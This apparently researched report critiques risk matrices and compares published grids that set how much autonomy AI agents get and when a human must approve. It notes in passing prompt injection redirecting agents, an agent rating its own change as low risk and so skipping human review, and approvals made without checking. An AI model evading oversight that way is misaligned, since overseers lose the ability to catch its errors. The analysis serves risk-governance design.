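# Flaws of severity-likelihood risk matrices and the grids that set AI agent autonomy

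## What a risk matrix is and how one could set an AI agent's autonomy

A risk matrix is a table that sorts hazards by how likely they are and how much harm they would do. Usually each row is a range of likelihood, each column is a range of severity, and each cell gives a level of risk, such as "high" or "low". Engineers use these tables to choose which hazards to deal with first, and managers use them to decide who must sign off on the ones that remain. Armed forces, shipping regulators, offshore oil and gas operators and workplace safety departments all have their own versions.

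Organisations that use AI agents (programs built on an AI model that can send messages, change files or make payments) face a similar decision about which actions the software can take unsupervised and which should wait for a person. Several recent proposals make this decision with a table much like a risk matrix. Risk matrices have had serious critics since the 2000s. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, credits Anthony Cox and his team with starting the criticism and discusses 24 problems, including cases in which a matrix scores the smaller of two risks above the larger. If the tables for AI agents share such problems, this will affect which actions go unchecked.

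### The five steps

MIL-STD-882, the US military's standard for system safety, contains a complete risk matrix. Suppose an engineer reviewing a new truck notices that a hydraulic line might burst while a mechanic is working beside it. The truck is invented, but the categories come from the 2012 edition of the standard, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (882E).

1. Rate the likelihood. The standard has five working levels, from Frequent (A) to Improbable (E), and a sixth, Eliminated (F), for a hazard that no longer exists. Engineers should use data on failure rates where they have them and go by the wording of the levels where they do not. This team thinks a burst likely to happen at some time in the life of a truck, which makes it Occasional, level C.
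2. Rate the severity. There are four categories, from Catastrophic (1) to Negligible (4), each with its own tests for injury, environmental damage and money. A death is Catastrophic, and so is a loss of $10 million or more. A permanent partial disability is Critical, as is a loss of at least $1 million but less than $10 million. The mechanic could lose the use of a hand, so the team picks Critical, category 2.
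3. Find the cell. Category 2 and level C give the code 2C.
4. Read off the level. Every code has one of four levels: High, Serious, Medium or Low. The level for 2C is Serious.
5. Act on it. The engineers look for ways to lower the risk, starting with a different design and leaving training and protective gear for last. An official with the right authority must then accept whatever risk remains before anyone is exposed to it, and because the level is Serious, a representative of the truck's users has to concur formally.

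The first four steps matter only because the fifth attaches a duty to the rating. Here, a "Serious" rating means that more people must look at the hazard before work goes ahead. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guidance page for defence projects, recommends the matrix as a way to bring the main risks to senior managers without swamping them in lesser ones. This use makes the matrix an obvious candidate for deciding when an AI agent should interrupt a human.

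### Where the tables come from and why people like them

The first MIL-STD-882 dates from July 1969. Its successor, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), already had the four severity categories, along with six probability levels from Frequent to Impossible. It treated severity alone as generally enough in early design, when engineers can still remove a hazard, and added probability for the hazards that remained. Its example of how to set priorities was to give each severity category and probability level a number, combine the numbers mathematically, and rank hazards by the result.

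Some of the categories have rather casual origins. In the 2012 edition, "Improbable" generally means less than one chance in a million. Slides on the standard's history from NDIA, a US defence industry association, trace that figure to the munitions field, where a probability that small had seemed out of reach. A committee settled the numbers. According to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), the edition now in force is an amended version of the 2012 text.

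Workplace safety also adopted the risk matrix. Jensen and Hansen (2020), in *Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns*, describe the common form, in which red cells mark the highest risk, green the lowest, and yellow and sometimes orange the levels between. Many designers also number the rows and columns from 1 upwards and write the product of the two numbers in each cell, so a five-by-five table has scores from 1 to 25. They then group cells with similar scores into one level. Jensen and Hansen cite two examples of this method from reputable standards committees.

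According to the UK Ministry of Defence, a risk matrix gives a quick view of the most significant issues, is easy for non-specialists to follow, and can put injury, pollution and financial loss in one table if people can state them all in a common unit such as money. Krisper, who would like to see risk matrices abolished, concedes that they are simple and that people instantly understand the traffic-light colours, and observes that people use them especially when they have little or no data. An organisation that gives an AI agent a new task is usually in that position, with no record of how often the agent fails at it.

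### Ranks and expected loss

The numbers on the edges of such a table are ranks, not quantities. They form an ordinal scale, which gives only order, so 4 is above 2 but doesn't mean twice as much. In a race, for example, the runner who finishes fourth comes in after the runner who finishes second, but their places don't show how far apart they were.

Krisper draws on Stevens's classification of scales, which sorts them by the operations that make sense on them. On a nominal scale, such as kinds of fruit, one can only say whether two things are the same. On an ordinal scale, one can also rank them. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, the differences between values are also meaningful. Multiplication and division make sense only on a ratio scale, such as weight, distance or probability. Probability and money lost are both on ratio scales, but replacing "2%" with "band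 4" and "$2,000" with "band 3" (a band is one category on a rating scale) puts them on ordinal scales. Jensen and Hansen point out that neither multiplying nor adding such ranks is a proper operation. They think the problem is worst for severity, where the step from one rank to the next can hide a very large difference in harm.

To judge whether a score misleads, one needs something to compare it with. The usual choice is expected loss, the probability of a failure multiplied by the loss it causes:

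expected loss = probability of failure × loss if it fails

An action with a 2% chance of losing $2,000 has an expected loss of $40. This is an average over many such actions. In a thousand of them, about twenty would fail, losing about $40,000 in total. Expected loss doesn't reflect that a firm has more reason to fear one loss that would bankrupt it than a string of small losses with the same average. It is still a good first measure, because the probability and the size of the loss are both real quantities, and doubling either one doubles the expected loss.

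### What an AI agent is, and what its autonomy is

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare two companies' definitions. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. These differences matter little for a risk table. Here, an AI agent is software that is built on an AI model and takes actions through tools. A tool is any function that lets the software access something outside itself, such as a mailbox, a file system or a bank account.

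People tend to confuse autonomy with ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult someone before each step. The paper also describes an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching, which has high autonomy but little power to do harm. An organisation can therefore choose an agent's autonomy without changing its abilities, which is why a table for setting autonomy can be useful.

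Feng and colleagues distinguish five levels, each named after the user's role. The web edition of their essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, illustrates all five with a user who wants a research report on generative AI in the United States. The agent's model and tools stay the same throughout. At level 1 the user is an operator. She plans and does the work, while the agent suggests search queries, summarises a page when she asks, or completes a line of code. At level 2 she is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, she edits it, the two divide the tasks, and she can take over the agent's share at any time. At level 3 she is a consultant. The agent leads, and she comments on the plan and the findings and can pause the work, but she may have no way to take control directly.

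The last two levels matter most for risk tables. At level 4 the user is an approver, and the agent contacts her only when it is stuck or needs her consent, for example to ask for a password or to get her approval for a report format. At level 5 she is an observer, who can read the activity log but can influence the agent only with an emergency off-switch.

The idea of grading machines this way is much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five roles, traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely controlled undersea work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, sorts them by the same five roles.

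### From a risk table to a rule for agents

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that as agents carry out longer chains of actions, people cannot approve each one, so oversight should vary with an action's risk, its sensitivity and whether anyone can reverse it. Feng and colleagues worry that disengaged users may approve requests without checking them, in which case the approval protects nobody. They also leave open the central question of how an agent at level 4 can know which actions are consequential enough to bring to its user.

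Developers can already control when an AI agent acts alone. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how people build these systems, describes some agents that stop for confirmation before any potentially consequential action, some that act first and present the result for inspection, and some that run freely until a warning sign appears, such as an irreversible operation. An operator can choose a different arrangement for each task and each tool. Operators still need a rule for assigning actions to these arrangements, and a risk matrix offers one. Its cells would contain "the agent acts alone" or "a human approves first" instead of "Low" or "High", and the five steps would stay the same.

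The US military standard also has a table that includes autonomy. For software, the Department of Defense does not rely on severity and probability alone, because nobody can work out a software function's chance of failure from historical data the way they can for hardware. Its software table pairs severity with the degree of control the software has, from "Autonomous" down to "No Safety Impact", and each cell prescribes an amount of analysis and testing. Autonomy is an input to this table, but it is the output of a tiering grid for agents, meaning any table or score that turns ratings into an autonomy tier.

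### An example grid

The following grid is invented, but each part of it is common. A company rates each action its agent might take on two scales, the likelihood that the action fails and the loss if it does, each with five bands numbered 1 to 5. Neighbouring bands are a factor of ten apart, which the UK Ministry of Defence describes as typical where designers state likelihood and severity in figures. The cut-offs for likelihood are those Krisper gives for a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100. The score is the product of the two band numbers. If the score is 1 to 5, the agent acts alone. If it is 6 to 10, the agent acts and someone audits the action later. If it is 12 or more, a human approves the action first. A score of 11 is impossible.

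| Likelihood of failure per action | Under $100 (1) | $100 to $1,000 (2) | $1,000 to $10,000 (3) | $10,000 to $100,000 (4) | Over $100,000 (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% (5) | 5, alone | 10, audit | 15, approval | 20, approval | 25, approval |
| 1% to 10% (4) | 4, alone | 8, audit | 12, approval | 16, approval | 20, approval |
| 0.1% to 1% (3) | 3, alone | 6, audit | 9, audit | 12, approval | 15, approval |
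| 0.01% to 0.1% (2) | 2, alone | 4, alone | 6, audit | 8, audit | 10, audit |
| Under 0.01% (1) | 1, alone | 2, alone | 3, alone | 4, alone | 5, alone |

In Feng and colleagues' terms, the human is an approver for eight of the 25 cells and close to an observer for the other 17, though in seven of those the human must read the log afterwards. The agent as a whole is therefore at level 4.

Consider three actions an agent could take. It could pay a supplier's invoice, with a 2% chance of a mistake that costs $2,000. It could renew a contract, with a 9% chance of accepting terms that cost the company $9,000. Or it could move a customer database to a new system, with a 0.02% chance of destroying records worth $5 million. Suppose these figures are exact, though a real company would have only estimates.

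| Action | Chance of failure | Loss if it fails | Expected loss | Bands (likelihood × loss) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier payment | 2% | $2,000 | $40 | 4 × 3 | 12 |
| Contract renewal | 9% | $9,000 | $810 | 4 × 3 | 12 |
| Database migration | 0.02% | $5,000,000 | $1,000 | 2 × 5 | 10 |

Under the grid, the agent must ask a person before it pays the supplier or renews the contract. It migrates the database without asking, and an auditor looks at the result later, even though the migration has the largest expected loss of the three.

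## The grids now proposed for AI agents

Most of the grids that companies and researchers have published for AI agents leave out the likelihood of failure, one of the example grid's two ratings. They instead rate how much freedom the agent has, what it can access, or whether anyone can undo its actions. Some grids sort single actions, and the result can determine which ones a human must approve. Others score a whole agent, and the score determines how much testing and monitoring it gets.

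### Singapore's framework and the Dayos case

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) contains the closest thing to a risk matrix. It is guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that want to deploy agents. The current version, 1.5, incorporates comments from more than 60 companies. IMDA defines risk as a function of likelihood and impact, and lists five factors for each.

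| Factors that affect impact | Factors that affect likelihood |
|---|---|
| How much error the domain and use case can tolerate | How far the agent sets its own steps instead of following a procedure |
| Whether the agent can see sensitive data | How complex the task is |
| Whether it can act on external systems | Whether it is exposed to external systems, and who maintains them |
| Whether it can only read or also write, and how many kinds of action it has | Whether an outside party provides or runs the agent |
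| Whether anyone can easily reverse its actions | How complex the whole system is, for example with several agents interacting |

External systems are on both lists. They raise the impact of a failure because an agent that sends data to another company's service can leak the data or overload the service. They also raise the likelihood of a failure, because an agent that reads web pages may come across text that an attacker wrote to redirect it (a prompt injection).

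The organisation rates its own use case, but IMDA gives it no scale or cells. Two firms could give the same answers on all ten factors and still disagree about whether the use case is too risky for an agent. IMDA is more definite about approvals, where its advice does not depend on likelihood. It recommends that a human approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount.

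IMDA also describes a full tiering grid built by Dayos, a Singapore-based company that sells software for automating office work. Before Dayos replaced its own IT ticketing system with an AI agent, it scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake by the agent would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The scores put each type of ticket in one of three tiers.

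| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes an action, and carries it out when the user who filed the ticket confirms. A reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. |
| 2: moderate severity, partially reversible | 30% | Corrections to links between systems, diagnosis of failed connections | Finds the probable cause and writes up a fix. An engineer must sign off before anything happens. |
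| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission modifications | Nothing. People do the work. |

None of the questions is about how often the agent gets a type of ticket wrong. The answer to the one about human review is also ambiguous, since a step that nobody can realistically check might be a reason to let the agent run or to keep it away. IMDA doesn't give the scores or the rule for combining them, and the tier descriptions mention only severity and reversibility.

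A ticket's tier also depends on how someone labels it. Access requests are in Tier 1 and permission modifications are in Tier 3, yet granting an access request usually means changing somebody's permissions. Dayos argues that errors in Tier 1 do no lasting damage because every action there is reversible, but reversing an action does not always reverse its consequences. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can reverse the reset in a minute, but the impostor will still know whatever they read in the meantime. The person who requests a Tier 1 action also confirms it, so the impostor would confirm the reset.

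### Grids that sort single actions

Microsoft's *Define risk-based autonomy and action boundaries*, a training unit for software developers, has a table that sorts an agent's actions into four risk levels. Edits to documentation and formatting are low risk, and the agent makes them without a human. Updates to outside code that a program relies on are medium risk, so the agent proposes them and they must pass automatic checks. Changes to infrastructure or to the automated workflows that build the software are high risk, and the code's owners must approve them. Deploying to the live system, or getting access to its passwords and keys, is critical and requires named reviewers and evidence for an audit. Microsoft bases the levels on a change's impact and how easily it can be reversed.

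In Microsoft's sample code, a script reads a risk label from the agent's plan file. If the label is "low", the plan goes ahead, and any other label sends it to a human. Microsoft prefers a label to a written explanation because software can enforce a label the same way every time, but the label can still be wrong. If an agent wrongly rates its own change as low risk, the plan skips the human who might have noticed the mistake. Microsoft advises treating changes to any of three sensitive folders as high risk by default, which would catch some of these errors, but the sample script doesn't check which folders a plan touches.

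Mo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents*, use a checklist. Their example is an agent that makes phone calls for its user. Each row of the table is an event that could lead to a call, each column is an indicator such as privacy, confidentiality of data or auditability, and whoever does the analysis ticks the indicators that the event satisfies. The ticks lead to a level from 0 to 3:

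- At level 0 the user accepts the risk, and the agent calls on its own.
- At level 1 the aim is to reduce the risk, so someone analyses the user's past calls for safer options.
- At level 2 the user transfers the risk by choosing an AI service with enough insurance.
- At level 3 the agent gives up the call.

Mo and colleagues don't state how many ticks each level requires. None of the four responses is to ask the user first, the usual middle option in the other schemes. Mo and colleagues also describe a second method, which estimates risk with probability models such as Monte Carlo simulation (running a model many times with random inputs to see how often each result occurs), but they apply only the checklist to the phone example.

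The most elaborate way of rating single actions is a score from 0 to 100. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, have a language model do most of the rating, with a human reviewing uncertain cases. The model breaks an action down by dimension, such as consent, privacy or reversibility, and gives each dimension a rating from 0 to 1. If the action occurs in several contexts, the rating is a weighted average over them. Each dimension also has a weight, and the score is

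score = 100 × (sum of weight × rating) ÷ (sum of weights)

With the sample thresholds, the system approves an action automatically if it scores below 30, applies some safeguard between 30 and 60, and sends it to a human at 60 or above. The test case is an agent that signs its user up to websites. One sign-up, on a site that the system doesn't trust, scores 58. Its worst dimensions are consent at 0.80, autonomy at 0.72 and reversibility at 0.55. Since 58 is just inside the middle range, the agent asks the user to confirm which email address to use, verifies the user's identity, and then submits the form.

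The score depends heavily on the weights. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest, as an example, giving 50% of the weight to general principles such as fairness and transparency, 40% to the rules of the field, and 10% to risks specific to the action. An action rated 1, the maximum, for its specific risks and 0.2 for everything else scores 100 × (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1) = 28, and the system approves it automatically. To help with such cases, they also compute how unevenly the risk is spread and recommend reviewing outliers when the score is low but the spread is wide, though their sample thresholds use only the score.

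AURA also has a memory. If a user keeps approving sign-ups after a notification, the agent can make future low-risk sign-ups without asking. This saves the user trouble, but it makes Feng and colleagues' worry about people who approve requests without reading them more serious, because such a user would be teaching the system to stop asking. OpenAI (2026) also uses a model as the reviewer in its coding agent Codex. This second agent can approve a low-risk action, or a high-risk one if the user has sufficiently authorised it.

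### Scores for a whole agent

A bank or hospital may want to classify an agent once, before deployment, instead of rating every action. The four grids that do this all use the agent's autonomy as an input, so an organisation can't use them to determine directly how much autonomy to allow. It can still try a level of autonomy, check the resulting tier, and lower the autonomy until the tier is acceptable.

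Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) is built for this kind of adjustment. The alliance, an industry body for cloud security, multiplies four ratings:

risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Criticality is how much the business depends on the system. Permission is what the system can read, change or run. Impact is the most harm that one bad event could plausibly cause. The organisation's own risk staff rate the system, usually a product they are buying, and rate it again when they renew the contract or the product changes significantly. The alliance describes a five-point scale for each factor but then lists only three points, from 1 for low to 3 for high. With three points, the maximum score is 81.

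Its low-risk example is a tool that suggests marketing text, rated 1 on every factor for a total of 1. Its high-risk example is an agent that can change who has access to what in a live system. The ratings are 3, 2, 3 and 3, which multiply to 54, but the alliance prints 48. *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), a preview the Cloud Security Alliance released about two weeks earlier, also gives 48. The example is high risk either way, but the error suggests that nobody checked the arithmetic.

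The scores place each system in one of three tiers, which determines how many of the alliance's more than 240 security controls the system needs and how strictly to apply them. The alliance wants assessors to keep the four separate ratings alongside the total, because two systems with the same total can be risky in very different ways.

Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, multiplies only two ratings. He starts from a scheme by Amazon Web Services that has four steps, from agents that only read data when a human starts them to agents that start work themselves. Huang objects that this mixes up what an agent can do with how independently it does it, and he separates the two. Read-only access scores 1, write-only 2, and both together 3. An agent whose decisions mostly need human approval scores 1, one that needs approval only for high-risk operations scores 2,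 and a fully autonomous one scores 3. The product gives the tier:

- A score of 1 or 2 needs standard controls.
- A score of 3 or 4 needs closer monitoring.
- A score of 6 needs approval from the organisation's leadership.
- A score of 9 needs a comprehensive security programme, including AI tools that watch the agent.

Huang's examples don't always match his scores. A fraud-detection agent that reads transactions around the clock without asking anyone scores 1 × 3 = 3. An agent that can write data, but only with human approval, scores 2 × 1 = 2. Huang nevertheless calls the fraud agent the lower risk because it cannot change anything.

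The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* avoids multiplication. The user scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions: autonomy, decision scope, temporal coupling (whether errors can build up over a chain of steps), action authority, system reach, blast radius (how many people a failure affects), persistence of memory, reversibility, control over other agents, data sensitivity, aggregation risk (harm from combining pieces of data), and the number of ways data can leave. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, as does full autonomy (Feng and colleagues' level 5). This is a veto rule, meaning that one criterion can decide the result regardless of the others. Otherwise, an agent with at least one 2 is in the middle tier, and an agent that scores 1 on everything is in the lowest. The formula also takes an average, but this never changes the tier, because the average can't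 reach the cut-off of 1.5 unless some dimension scores 2 or more.

The lowest tier requires documentation, basic human oversight and logs. The middle tier adds measures such as an off-switch and limits on the agent's behaviour. The top tier adds outside validation and reports to regulators, and may also require board approval.

The framework includes examples for seven typical kinds of agent, with four in the top tier, three in the middle and none in the lowest. One of the four is a decision-support tool that only gives advice. Its scores average 1.42, but it gets a 3 for data sensitivity because some of these tools handle regulated medical or financial data. An averaging rule would have hidden that 3. The result for transaction agents, which buy things and make payments, is less convincing. The rubric gives a 3 for action authority to any agent with full authority to execute transactions,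 but the example gives these agents a 1, which keeps them out of the top tier. The framework describes the scores as illustrative and says that different users can reach different results from the same rubric.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), written for banks, uses a weighted sum of three scores. The impact score runs from 1 to 10 and measures the most harm a wrong output could do. The head of the business line assigns it, and the chief risk officer or a deputy countersigns. The "degree of autonomy" runs from 1, where a human approves every action, to 5, where no human reviews individual actions. The tool score adds 0.5 points for each tool that can only read internal data and 5 for each one that can do something irreversible, such as a wire transfer, up to a total of 20.

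risk = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool score

An agent that executes trades, with an impact of 10, full autonomy and a tool score of 13, gets 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 13 = 35.2 out of a possible 38. A score of 28.5 or more is Tier 1, the strictest, and a score below 15.2 is Tier 3. The limit on tools is meant to keep an agent with dozens of harmless tools from looking dangerous. One example agent has 60 read-only tools, the most in the set, and scores only 9.2.

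If a human approves every action an agent takes, the formula also puts the agent in Tier 3, the lowest tier, however much harm it could do. Autonomy is then 1, so the score can't exceed 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14. Narayanan and Nagaraj don't discuss this effect. A Tier 1 agent must pass tests with malicious inputs before the bank deploys it, but a Tier 3 agent needs only a check on its outputs, so the bank would be relying almost entirely on the person who approves the actions.

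### A score for security flaws

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has a draft scoring system for agents called AIVSS, now at version 0.8. It rates security flaws to set the order in which to fix them, and doesn't assign autonomy. It is relevant here because companies may well use a ready-made agent risk score for that purpose, and because it has the most careful instructions about what such a score means.

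An assessor starts with the flaw's rating from 0 to 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for software vulnerabilities. The assessor then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, including autonomy, tools, memory, opacity and the ability to modify itself. The sum of the factors determines how much of the gap between the CVSS rating and 10 the agent's abilities fill:

uplift = (10 − CVSS rating) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

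The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown that an attack works, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The assessor then multiplies the total by 1, 0.83 or 0.67, with lower multipliers for stronger safeguards. For example, if an agent's factors add up to 6 and it has a flaw with a CVSS rating of 8.0 and a demonstrated attack, the uplift is 2 × 0.6 × 0.97 = 1.16. This raises the score from 8.0 to 9.2, or from "high" to "critical". Strong safeguards reduce it to 6.1, which is below the CVSS rating, although OWASP describes that rating as a floor.

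OWASP warns that its scores are ordinal. It tells users not to average them and to treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equal. It also calls the 0.67 a provisional value that its designers agreed on and that still needs calibration against real deployments.

### Which grids rate likelihood, and what evidence they have

Of the ten grids described here, only IMDA's has a separate rating for likelihood, and IMDA provides no scale for it. OWASP's threat multiplier comes closest among the others, but it covers deliberate attacks, not ordinary mistakes. None of the ten calls for an estimate of the probability that the agent will fail.

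The Cloud Security Alliance leaves out likelihood deliberately. It argues that threats keep changing while the potential harm from a failure stays the same, so harm is the better basis for classification. The database migration in the example grid supports this view, because a grid based only on the size of the loss would have sent it to a human. But such a grid gives the same result for an agent that botches one migration in ten and one that botches one in a million. An organisation that uses it can reward a reliable agent with more freedom only by changing the grid.

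The usual substitutes for likelihood also differ from one another. Reversibility affects how much damage remains after someone notices it, so it belongs under severity, where IMDA lists it. Autonomy and access are closer to likelihood, though access also affects how much harm is possible.

Nobody appears to have checked whether the actions or agents that these grids place in stricter tiers go wrong more often or do more damage. Satta Chiris and Mishra criticize the field for lacking an empirically validated framework, but support their own with one sample case and no figures for its benefits. Narayanan and Nagaraj take the tiers as given in their simulation, which tests how one agent's failure spreads to others and whether a monitor notices changes in an agent's reasoning.

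Dayos's grid is the only one here that IMDA or anyone else describes in use at a named company. The switch reportedly took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. Those are good reasons to use an agent, but they don't show that the tickets are in the right tiers. Dayos could check this for Tiers 1 and 2, because reviewers audit a sample of Tier 1 tickets and engineers see every Tier 2 proposal. Tier 3 would be harder to check because the agent never attempts those tickets, so there is no record of how well it would have done.

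| Grid | What it rates | Likelihood axis? | What it uses instead | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | A use case | Yes, five factors but no scale | Nothing; autonomy counts towards likelihood, reversibility towards impact | Company case studies |
| Dayos | A type of IT ticket | No | Reversibility, feasibility of human review | One company's time and cost figures |
| Microsoft | A software change | No | Reversibility | None; training material |
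| Mo and colleagues | An event that triggers an action | Not in the checklist | Yes-or-no indicators such as privacy | A hypothetical phone call |
| Satta Chiris and Mishra | An action in its context | No | Reversibility, autonomy and consent, among other dimensions | One sample case |
| Cloud Security Alliance | An AI system | No, on purpose | Autonomy, access | Two example scores |
| Huang | An agent | No | Autonomy, access | Example agents |
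| *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* | An agent | No | Autonomy, access, reversibility | Illustrative scores for seven kinds of agent |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | An agent | No | Autonomy, and tools weighted by access and reversibility | A simulation with 17 invented agents |
| OWASP | A security flaw in an agent | Partly, for attacks | Autonomy, access and eight other factors | Calibration still to come |

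## Sorting into bands: ties between unequal risks and arbitrary boundaries

A grid for AI agents, whatever it rates, sorts the results into a few levels. Sorting makes the grid quick to use but loses information. It can put actions with very different risks on the same level and separate actions with almost the same risk.

### Unequal risks in the same cell

In the example grid, the supplier payment and the contract renewal share a cell with a score of 12, although the renewal's expected loss is about 20 times as large. Giving risks of very different size the same rating is called range compression.

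The width of the bands limits how far apart two tied risks can be. Expected losses in this cell range from $10 (1% of $1,000) to $1,000 (10% of $10,000), so two actions in it can differ by a factor of almost 100, the product of the two band widths (10 × 10). The outermost bands have no such limit, because "under 0.01%" extends down to zero and "over $100,000" has no upper limit.

If a designer used narrower bands, each a factor of two wide, two risks in the same cell could differ by at most a factor of four. But covering likelihoods from 0.01% to 100% would take 14 bands, and covering losses from $100 to $100,000 would take ten, so the grid would need at least 140 cells. Someone would also have to judge whether an agent fails 4% or 6% of the time, and organisations tend to use risk matrices when they don't have the data for that.

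Sorting also hides how sure the assessor is because, as Krisper points out, it replaces the assessor's range of uncertainty with the band's. An engineer who has measured a failure rate of 2% to 3% and one who is guessing at "a few percent" both write down band 4. An engineer whose estimate for the database migration ranges from 0.02% to 0.5% has to pick band 2 or band 3, and that choice determines whether a human must approve the migration first.

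Some scales for agents give different risks the same score. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) includes a scale for judging what an agent did with its tools. An agent whose actions carried almost no risk gets a 3, and one that risked a "possible" mild outcome without asking its user gets a 2. A "likely" mild outcome and a "possible" severe one both get a 1, and a likely severe one gets a 0. If the mild outcome is a misfiled document and the severe one is a leaked patient database, few people would consider the two risks that score 1 equal. The scale has no figures for "possible" or "severe", so nobody can calculate how much they differ.

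### How many pairs a matrix can rank

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical matrices reliably show which of two randomly chosen hazards is worse only a small fraction of the time, for example less than 10%.

This depends on what "at random" means. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that explains Cox's paper, gives the assumption that each risk's probability and impact are independent, and that each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, ranking two risks with the same rating is a coin flip, because the matrix doesn't distinguish them.

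A small matrix shows why so few pairs pass. Take three equal bands on each axis and the usual colours, with green for low risk, yellow for medium and red for high. Cox proved that only one colouring of this matrix meets some modest conditions of consistency. The left column and the bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow. The colours guarantee the right order only when one risk is green and the other red, because yellow cells overlap with both of the others. Five of the nine cells are green and one is red, so the chance of drawing such a pair is

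2 × 5/9 × 1/9 = 12%

In another 43% of pairs, both risks have the same colour. In the remaining 44%, one risk is yellow and the other isn't, so the colours usually give the right order but don't guarantee it. Cox's standard of comparing risks "correctly and unambiguously" is therefore strict, and a matrix that fails it can still be right more often than not.

Cox's assumption describes AI agents poorly. If failure rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, half of an agent's actions would fail more often than they succeeded, and no company would deploy it. The example grid would also be nearly useless for such an agent if losses were spread evenly between zero and $1 million, because 81% of actions would land in the top right cell and about two-thirds of all pairs would tie at 25. If actions were spread evenly over the grid's 25 cells, only 8% of pairs would have the same score, though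 34% would be in the same tier. The share of ties depends on the work a company gives its agent, so Cox's 10% figure doesn't carry over. An agent that does one kind of routine job will have most of its actions in a few cells, and many of them will tie.

The accuracy of the scores also depends on whether likelihood and loss rise together. If actions more likely to fail also caused larger losses, the actions would lie along the diagonal from the bottom left of the grid to the top right. The cells there cover separate ranges of expected loss, so the scores would correctly rank any two actions from different cells.

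Eight to Late describes the opposite pattern, with frequent small failures and rare large ones, as quite common. It is also plausible for agents, because companies have the most reason to test the actions that could cost them the most. Actions that follow this pattern lie along the other diagonal. Its three middle cells score 8, 9 and 8, yet all three cover the same range of expected losses, from $1 to $100, so the difference between an 8 and a 9 doesn't show which action is riskier. Cox warns that under this pattern a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random.

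### Small changes that cross a line

Sorting risks into bands hides large differences between tied risks and exaggerates small differences between risks on either side of a boundary. Suppose the company gets new test results for the database migration, where a failure would cost $5 million.

| Change in estimated failure rate | Expected loss | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% to 0.09% | $550 to $4,500 | 10 before and after | Audit afterwards, as before |
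| 0.09% to 0.11% | $4,500 to $5,500 | 10 to 15 | A human must now approve first |

In the first row, the agent becomes eight times as likely to destroy the records, but its tier stays the same. In the second row, the tier changes even though the rate barely moves. Over 10,000 migrations, rates of 0.09% and 0.11% mean about 9 and 11 failures, a difference that could easily be chance.

Any rule with a threshold has this problem to some extent. If the company required approval whenever the expected loss was over $5,000, the migration would also change tiers between 0.09% and 0.11%. Krisper accepts that purely quantitative methods need a somewhat arbitrary limit too. But a limit on expected loss is a single amount of money, and managers can argue about whether it is the right one. The 0.1% line in the example grid corresponds to an expected loss of $100 for an action that could lose $100,000,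 but $5,000 for the migration.

A line between bands can also distract people from the size of a risk. The Winton Centre's *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a leaflet on studies by a Cambridge risk communication group, reports that people preferred to move a risk from one colour to another, and that very numerate people were the most likely to have this bias. An engineer with limited time might therefore cut the migration's failure rate from 0.11% to 0.09%, which saves $1,000 per migration on average and removes the approval step. Cutting it from 0.09% to 0.011% saves $3,950 but leaves the migration in the same band. The same group asked members of the public which of two risks on a matrix was worse according to the numbers, and they got 7 of 18 comparisons right.

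Krisper's example from the car industry shows how much money can depend on one line. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for car electronics, engineers rank a hazard on severity, on how often drivers are exposed to it, and on how well they could control it, then add the three ranks. A total of 10 puts a component in the strictest class, D, and a total of 9 puts it in class C, which according to Krisper halves the development effort. Some lines between ranks are vague. One, which can decide between class C and the less strict class B, separates situations that occur "a few times a year for the great majority of drivers" from ones that occur "once a month or more often for an average driver". Nobody has defined whether six times a year is above or below that line. The standard also lets engineers define exposure by how often a situation occurs or by its share of driving time, and switching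 between the two can change the rank completely.

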